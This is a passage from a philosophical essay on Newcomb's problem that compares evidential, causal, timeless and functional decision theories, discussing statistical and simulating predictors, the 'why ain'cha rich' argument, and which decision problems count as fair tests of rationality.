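If TDT recommends one-boxing only when the prediction depends on your computation, its advice depends on how the predictor works. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and that the predictor knows only where you come from. Or the predictor might paint the clear box your favourite colour, knowing that you will struggle to leave it behind. Both predictors could do better than chance without running or representing anything like your reasoning. MacAskill concludes that an FDT agent should two-box against them,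 and against most other predictors one could realistically meet. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft, suggested that defenders of the theory could accept this. MacAskill thinks this would give up much of the theory's appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation.

That is true if the appeal of one-boxing lies in the winnings. It is less true of Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on the predictor being different from a gene. A predictor that looks only at nationality is much more like a gene. The precommitment test gives the same result, because resolving to take one box does not change whether you are Scottish.

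Evidential agents will also often two-box against such a predictor. If you know that you are Scottish and that the predictor considers nothing else, you already know what it forecast, so your choice adds no evidence. Neal makes the same point about a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and she knows how such students choose. EDT and TDT give different advice only if you don't know which trait the predictor uses, or what people with your trait usually do.

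Neal describes a predictor of this sort that someone could build. It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts such as education, height and birthplace, and records how often people in each category one-box. Collecting the first records would require deceit, because the early participants must believe in a predictor that does not yet work. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then predicts correctly for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. An evidential agent needs only 50.05% accuracy to one-box, so EDT tells you to take one box if you don't know your category and have no reason to think you are unusual.

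Neal would take both boxes. He argues that if you knew which influences linked your choice to the forecast, you would see that two-boxing was better whatever they were. He concludes that you should two-box even if you don't know them, just as you should smoke without knowing whether you have the lesion. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher sympathetic to EDT, rejects this kind of argument. He says that an agent faces a different problem before it learns the causes, because its act is still evidence about them, and that dismissing this evidence assumes EDT is wrong.

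The right choice for a timeless agent is less clear. Yudkowsky treats two carriers of the gum gene as running essentially the same computation, with only their names changed. The people in Neal's records might likewise be running essentially the same computation as you. If many of them reasoned as you do, a different output from your computation would have changed their choices, the statistics and perhaps the forecast, so you should take one box. If few of them did, your output would make too little difference to the statistics, and you should take both. So a timeless agent cannot simply two-box against every statistical predictor, contrary to what MacAskill supposes. It would need to know how many strangers share its reasoning, and TDT includes no way to measure that.

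### Tiny changes and the meaning of "same computation"

MacAskill also argues that FDT draws a sharp line where none exists. Suppose a lesion both inclines people to one-box and causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. An FDT agent would two-box. Now suppose instead that somebody examines the lesion, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts the money in the box. This looks like a prediction, so the agent should presumably one-box, but it seems arbitrary that involving a person should matter so much. The lesion could also become gradually more complicated and more like a predictor across a series of cases. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

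A defender can deny that adding a person matters, because someone who only reads off a lesion isn't running your computation, and neither is the lesion. The gradual series is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a predictor's model is imperfect, the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated", which suggests that it comes in degrees. If so, the advice would still switch at some point, but only where the two options were almost equally good. Every theory that compares expected values, including EDT, switches in this way.

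This reply works well if you are only unsure what the predictor does. Suppose you assign probability s to the predictor simulating you perfectly, and the rest to it reading a trait that your output doesn't affect. The expected payoff from one-boxing is then higher by s × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so you should one-box if s is above 1 in 1,000. But in MacAskill's series you know exactly how each lesion works. The reply then requires a measure of how much a predictor partway along the series depends on your computation, and nobody has supplied one.

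MacAskill's last objection on this point is that there may be no fact about which computation a physical process carries out. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means "negative" abroad, the foreign calculator computes something different, but if it means "positive", the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill sees no deeper fact that could settle which is right, so an FDT agent should one-box under one interpretation of the predictor's machinery and two-box under another.

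The calculator example does not quite establish this. Someone who saw 7336 on our calculator would expect −7336 on the foreign one, whatever the minus sign meant. Both displays depend on the same sum, and a timeless diagram can represent that dependence without specifying whether the algorithms are identical.

MacAskill's stronger example relies on the fact that, on most accounts of computation, a process runs an algorithm if you can map its physical states onto the algorithm's steps. With enough freedom in the mapping, a process may run very many algorithms at once, and part of the US economy might happen to match your decision procedure. To suppose that your procedure gave a different output, you would then have to suppose a different economy too, although the economy is plainly irrelevant to the boxes. FDT needs a rule that excludes such accidental matches. In the comments on the post,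 Demski replied that FDT was partly vague by design and that other theories face similar difficulties. EDT, for example, runs into trouble when the agent is a program that can prove facts about its own choices. This reply doesn't supply the rule that FDT needs.

### Causal routes to one-boxing

Neal thinks the method of prediction matters for a causal agent too. He argues that a predictor could be right 9,999 times in 10,000 only by simulating your thoughts in detail. Functionalism holds that a mind depends on how its parts work, not on what they are made of, so on this view the simulation would be conscious. It would have the same thoughts as you, so you could not tell whether you were the simulation or the real participant.

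If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half. Choosing one box gains the real participant $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and costs $1,000 if you are not, so its expected advantage is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A causal agent therefore takes one box. This conclusion depends on functionalism and on the simulation caring about the real participant. A simulation that cared only about itself would have nothing at stake, so you should choose as though you were real and take both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who is never sure of being the simulation.

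Neal also reports a causal argument by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2011). Spohn holds that you have in effect decided before the prediction is made, even if you have never considered the problem, because thinking about it only reveals a view you already held. That earlier decision can then cause the prediction in the ordinary way. Neal objects that people do reconsider their views and reach quite different conclusions. MacDermott and colleagues similarly propose that the agent choose a decision rule to which the predictor responds, but Spohn places the decision itself in the past.

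Neal's argument applies to the case where TDT is clearest. *Timeless Decision Theory* allows the simulated Andy to see walls of a different colour, provided that Andy doesn't know which colour marks the real room. Andy then can't tell whether he is real or simulated, so a causal agent who accepts Neal's assumptions will also one-box.

Separating the theories requires a predictor that works out Andy's answer without creating another Andy. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible, and compares it to how the young Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. Such a shortcut need not involve a mind that Andy could mistake for his own. Neal says he would treat even a detailed simulation like a statistical forecast if it were not conscious, and would take both boxes. A timeless agent would still take only one box, because the shortcut would have given a different answer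 if Andy's computation had.

| Case | EDT | EDT with Eells's defence | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing gum | Abstain | Chew | Chew | Chew |
| Newcomb's Soda | Chocolate | Vanilla, if the reconsidering settles | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Predictor runs a conscious simulation | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes, or one if you might be the simulation | One box |
| Predictor works out your reasoning by a shortcut | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
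| Predictor reads a trait you don't know about | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Predictor uses statistics about people like you | One box, if you seem typical | Two boxes | Two boxes | Depends on how many of them share your computation |

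## Does it count against two-boxers that they end up poorer?

Many one-boxers skip the dispute over formulas and point to the money. They ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The taunt contains an argument, which Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers are richer on average than two-boxers.
2. The best explanation is that one-boxing is rational and two-boxing is not.
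3. Therefore, one-boxing is rational and two-boxing is not.

A shorter version of the argument starts from the premise that a rational choice is one with the highest expected return. Wells points out that this premise assumes EDT, since an act's expected return is its evidential expected value. The version above doesn't assume EDT. Two-boxers accept its first premise, and even predict that they will end up poorer, but they reject its second.

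### Irene's options and Irene's choice

Gibbard and Harper explained the gap differently. If a good predictor richly rewards people whom it expects to be irrational, then irrational people will be rich. Joyce (1999) turned this answer into a dialogue. In his version, a psychologist offers you $1,000 on Monday. The Friday before, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse. Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel says that the psychologist knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. She admits that she would like to be Irene's type, but in saying so she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

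Wells illustrates the difference with a game in which the opaque box contains $1,000,000 if an observer judged yesterday that you have blue eyes. Every month, a blue-eyed player takes only the opaque box and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed player takes both boxes and nearly always gets $1,000. The blue-eyed player is richer but forgoes an extra $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have the brain feature that leads the predictor to fill the opaque box.

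This explanation works well for the statistical predictor in *When to take one box, when to take two*, which sorts people into two categories and is right 77% of the time. One-boxers would average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000. But within each category, the predictor fills the box equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers, so two-boxers average $1,000 more. The overall gap exists only because one-boxers are more common in the category for which the predictor fills the box more often.

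This way of dividing people up fails if the predictor runs an exact simulation, because everyone who finds a full box takes only that box. No two-boxer therefore has the same opportunity as a one-boxer. To say that Irene wasted $1,000, Rachel has to imagine Irene accepting the money after the psychologist correctly foresaw that she would refuse it. If Neal is right that a causal agent should one-box against a conscious simulation, that agent will be rich too, and the taunt won't apply to it.

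Gibbard and Harper also thought the taunt proves too much. They imagined an experiment in which people open the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand. Out of a million people, 10,000 found $1,000,000, and all but 100 of these left the thousand behind. Under both EDT and CDT, someone who already has the million should take the thousand as well. If riches showed who was rational, both theories would be wrong, which Gibbard and Harper considered absurd.

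In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a one-boxer named Erica defend EDT against this objection. She says that someone who sees a full box and someone who sees an empty one have different evidence, so they face different choices, and comparing their winnings is unfair. Yudkowsky cannot use her defence, because he thinks people should leave the thousand behind even when they can see the million.

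### Lewis's standoff

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agreed with Gibbard and Harper. He said the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, meaning it places the money before anyone chooses, so the irrational choice does not cause the reward. Two-boxers never turned down a million, because there was none for them to take when they chose.

Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must accept the principle behind this answer, that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich whatever rationality turns out to be. If they must, the taunt fails by their own standards. He tested this by imagining a predictor that announces a new policy. It will leave the million only if it expects you to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If neither choice is irrational according to EDT, it will leave nothing. You are almost certain that its prediction is correct.

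Let m₁ be your probability that the million is there if you take one box, and m₂ your probability that it is there if you take both. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × m₁ and two-boxing $1,000,000 × m₂ + $1,000, so EDT favours one-boxing exactly when m₁ is greater than m₂ + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

- **m₁ is less than m₂ + 0.001.** One-boxing is irrational under EDT, so the predictor rewards it. But then m₁ is close to 1 and m₂ is close to 0, which contradicts the assumption.
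- **m₁ equals m₂ + 0.001.** Neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. But then both probabilities are practically zero, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.
- **m₁ is greater than m₂ + 0.001.** Two-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards it. But then m₁ is close to 0 and m₂ is close to 1, another contradiction.

No predictor can carry out this policy, because convincing you that it has rewarded a choice makes that choice rational under EDT.

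Lewis considered the objection that you might reason that you will do the rational thing, so there is almost certainly no million, so the rational thing is to take both boxes. You would then give one-boxing a probability of zero, which would leave m₁ undefined and remove the contradiction in the first case. Lewis replied that someone still deliberating is not yet certain what they will do.

He regretfully concluded that the dispute is a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently deny that ending up poorer counts against them, while one-boxers can consistently insist that it does, because under EDT nobody can be sure, when choosing, that the predictor has richly rewarded only the irrational choice. The same proof works for TDT if the prediction depends on the player's computation, since promising to reward one output makes that output better. But the proof covers only what people expect when they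 choose. In Gibbard and Harper's experiment, an evidential agent can foresee, before opening the box, that most of the millionaires will be people who leave the thousand behind, which is irrational under EDT.

### Which problems are fair?

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky tries to resolve the standoff by specifying when an agent's poor results count against its rationality. He grants that sometimes they don't. In one example, box A holds $1,000, box B holds $2,000, and a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between them by alphabetical order. It reads your thoughts, so it won't spare her if you choose A in order to save her. An agent that could rewrite its own program should make itself choose alphabetically on this occasion. Yudkowsky doesn't think this makes choosing alphabetically more rational than weighing consequences, because the superintelligence is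 prejudiced in favour of one way of thinking.

He considers Newcomb's problem fair because it is decision-determined, meaning that the payoffs depend only on what the agent decides, or would decide, in choices that it actually faces. The predictor uses Andy's decision at 7 a.m. to fill the box, and Andy's decision at 8 a.m. settles which boxes he takes. Someone who took one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet would get the same million. The gum case is not decision-determined, because the death rate also depends on a gene.

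Nozick's original problem is unfair by this test because, under his rule against coin-tossing, someone who one-boxes after a toss gets less than someone who one-boxes after thinking. Yudkowsky drops this rule and instead assumes that you have no coin or that the predictor can foresee how it will land.

The requirement that the agent actually face the choices also matters. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an online essay, describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a predictor simulates what you would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and rewards you for two-boxing there. A causal agent gets $1,001,000 and an FDT agent gets $1,000. In the reverse case, "Newcomb's Apology", the predictor rewards one-boxing in the simulation, so the causal agent gets $1,000 and the FDT agent gets $1,001,000. If predictors may deceive the simulated agent about which problem it faces, no decision theory always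 wins.

CDT gives the best results in a narrower class of problems, which Yudkowsky calls action-determined, where the payoffs depend on the agent only through acts it has already performed. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor responds to a choice the agent has not yet made. Yudkowsky thinks a causal agent does badly in Newcomb's problem because it treats its own future choice as a fixed trait, like a gene.

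In an earlier post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he applies this to Rachel. He says she envies only Irene's choice, not her genes or her way of thinking, and since anyone can make that choice, his advice is "Just do the act you envy." But Rachel envies the million in Irene's account, and she believes refusing the $1,000 on Monday would not put it in hers. The advice helps her only if she already accepts that the deposit depends on her choice in the relevant way.

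### Would a causal agent rewrite itself?

If a causal agent could commit itself before the prediction is made, it would commit to taking one box. An agent that can edit its own program can do this by adding an instruction to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively consistent if it never wishes it used a different decision procedure. Causal agents fail this test in Newcomb's problem, and evidential agents fail it in the soda trial. A causal agent could pass by valuing causal reasoning for its own sake more than any amount of money, but Yudkowsky considers this kind of consistency trivial.

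He contrasts these agents with Gloria, an imaginary agent who works out which decision has the best outcome for whoever makes it, then makes that decision. She needs no advance warning because she already makes the choices that other agents wish they had committed to. A TDT agent is meant to decide as she does in every decision-determined problem whose workings it fully understands.

Yudkowsky goes too far in claiming that a causal agent who could settle in advance how to treat all such problems would turn itself into Gloria. Like Andy after 7 a.m., a causal agent gains nothing by changing itself once the predictor has examined it. So it would rewrite itself to one-box only against predictors that examine it after the change, whereas Gloria would also one-box against those that had already examined her.

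Yudkowsky also wants to show that problems of this kind arise in ordinary life. He borrows a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which your car breaks down in the desert at night and the only other driver can tell whether you are lying. You promise to pay him once you are home, but you both know that you never do what is worse for you, so he leaves you there. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 and he wants $100. He has no interest in rewarding irrationality and only wants to be sure of his money. Real people can guess each other's intentions to some extent, and Yudkowsky argues that even a slight ability to do so makes the causal calculation slightly wrong.

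Nearly everyone agrees that it would be better to be someone who pays. They disagree about whether you should pay once you are safely home. The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) thought that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit disagreed because he thought it can be rational to make yourself irrational. He used an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that an armed robber cannot gain anything by threatening him. It is rational for the man to take the drug even though he acts irrationally under its influence.

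Gauthier later weakened his principle. According to *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018), he came to think that you should follow through on a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. On this view, you should pay the driver, because without the plan to pay you would still be in the desert. But you should not carry out a failed threat if doing so leaves you worse off than if you had never made it.

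Yudkowsky's alphabetical example agrees with Parfit's general point that a disposition can be useful without making the resulting choice rational. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate reason to pay the driver, and he has one if the driver's forecast depends on the same computation as the agent's later choice. FDT agents pay because they don't take their rescue for granted when they evaluate each output. It is less clear whether TDT agents pay, because the 2009 formula doesn't specify whether facts the agent has already observed can vary with its output.

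### Does the definition of fairness assume the answer?

A causal theorist can accept that Newcomb's problem is decision-determined and still think it unfair to judge people by their winnings. Once the predictor has filled the box, Rachel can no more change its prediction than she can change her eye colour. Yudkowsky defines a fair problem as one where he would hold an agent's poor results against its rationality, which states his standard but doesn't justify it. He also matches each decision theory with the class of problems where it works best, so choosing which problems are fair largely decides which theory wins.

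The two-boxers' answer has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares say that "this problem rewards irrationality" may explain why a theory already known to be bad does well in one case, but cannot by itself discredit a new theory. We know that alphabetical choice is a bad rule because it does badly almost everywhere else. But the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational. Greene adds that the predictor rewards people for one-boxing, whether or not it is rational.

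In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify whether an act, an agent or a decision procedure is supposed to get the most utility. The best procedure may not always recommend the best act. A chess player wins by checkmate, but usually plays better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate.

MacAskill gives a case where this matters. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to choose the right. She left a note confirming that she expected this and put the bomb there. Under FDT, you should take the left box, because if your computation had returned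 "left", there would almost certainly have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks you should obviously pay the $100, since you know what will happen if you take either box.

MacAskill says that FDT does badly here on any precise interpretation of getting the most utility. That is true of acts, because taking the left box kills you, but not of procedures. People whose procedure returns "left" save $100 almost every time, and they do better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. The verdict on the example therefore depends heavily on MacAskill's distinction, but the example also makes judging a choice by the average success of its procedure look much less attractive. In a 2018 review of FDT, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly grants that one-boxers fare better when both boxes are transparent, but says they choose irrationally.

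Greene defends the opposite standard by comparing decision theories with medicines. Researchers test a medicine by varying the treatment, holding other factors constant and seeing how patients do. If we vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes constant, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory that people use, the predictions change too, and people whose theory recommends one-boxing do better. Greene thinks the second comparison is the right test of rationality. He finds it odd to regard a person's rationality as a handicap, like bad luck or false beliefs.

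Like Yudkowsky, he excludes problems that reward or punish people for their decision theory itself. If someone poisoned every patient who took a flu medicine, the deaths would not show that the medicine was ineffective. This analogy supports the fairness condition without assuming that one-boxing is right, but it does not show that one should test theories instead of acts.

Greene's approach supports TDT more than EDT, because he also wants a theory on which you should smoke in the lesion case and one-box when both boxes are transparent. But he judges a theory by what adopting it causes. If the predictor made its forecast before you were born, your decision theory could not have influenced it, and Greene says such a case doesn't test your rationality. Under TDT, you should still one-box in that case if the forecast depended on your computation, so Greene's defence doesn't cover everything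 TDT recommends.

### Equal opportunities and wealth created

Wells agrees that winnings can show who is rational, but only if everyone has the same opportunities. He has designed a game that meets this condition and makes evidential agents poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Before you choose, a reliable predictor forecasts which you will do and sets a light:

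| | Predictor expects you to take the box for free | Predictor expects you to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | Light on | Coin toss decides |
| Box contains the bill | Coin toss decides | Light off |

An agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Paying $3,000 for the box never changes its contents, but an evidential agent who sees the light will pay anyway. Suppose the predictor never errs. If the light is on, paying is evidence that the box contains the cheque, so the agent is certain to gain $3,000 if it pays. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill, for an average gain of $2,667. If the light is off, paying means an average loss of $3,667, and taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000. So the agent would pay whether the light was on or off, and would lose $2,000 on average. Because it foresees this,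 it pays $2,000 not to see the light, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

An evidential theorist might blame the loss on the agent's inability to commit itself in advance. Wells answers that causal agents can't commit either, and still do better. His argument is strong against EDT but does not affect TDT, because a timeless agent's computation influences the forecast and the light, but not the coin that determined what is in the box. The agent therefore takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and has no reason to avoid looking at the light. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that FDT agents never assign negative value to information.

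Wells and Yudkowsky also disagree about another of Wells's games, a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can look inside the opaque box for free or pay not to look. With a 90% accurate predictor, an evidential agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because it knows that it would two-box after seeing the contents. Agents who look and still take one box end up richest. Wells calls their theory "insane" and attributes their wealth to the opportunities the predictor gives them. Yudkowsky thinks it is right to take only the visible million and leave the thousand. Wells's demand for equal opportunities cannot settle this, because they disagree about whether a full box is an opportunity that comes before the choice or a result of how the agent chooses.

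Gallow's two-boxer, Chloe, proposes measuring the wealth people create instead of the wealth they end up with, since someone who inherits a fortune is not necessarily a wise investor. She compares what a person's choice brings them with what the alternative would have brought, holding fixed how often they would find the million. By this measure, two-boxing earns $1,000 and one-boxing wastes $1,000, no matter how rich the one-boxer becomes.

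Chloe accepts that rational people will sometimes be poorer. In another of Gallow's games, envelope Y contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if a 90% accurate predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X average $10, and people who take Y get $20. But people who take X could have got only $10 more on average by taking Y, while people who take Y could have got $70 more on average by taking X. Chloe takes X because people who take it forgo less money. A timeless agent takes Y if the prediction depends on its computation, since X would probably be empty if that computation output "X".

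Chloe's proposal explains how a two-boxer can value money and still regard one-boxers' wealth as irrelevant. It applies to TDT as well as EDT, but only if one calculates the alternative as a causal theorist would. A TDT agent facing a 90% accurate simulation, however, reasons that if its computation had returned "two-box", the million would probably not have been there, so by its calculation one-boxing creates $799,000.
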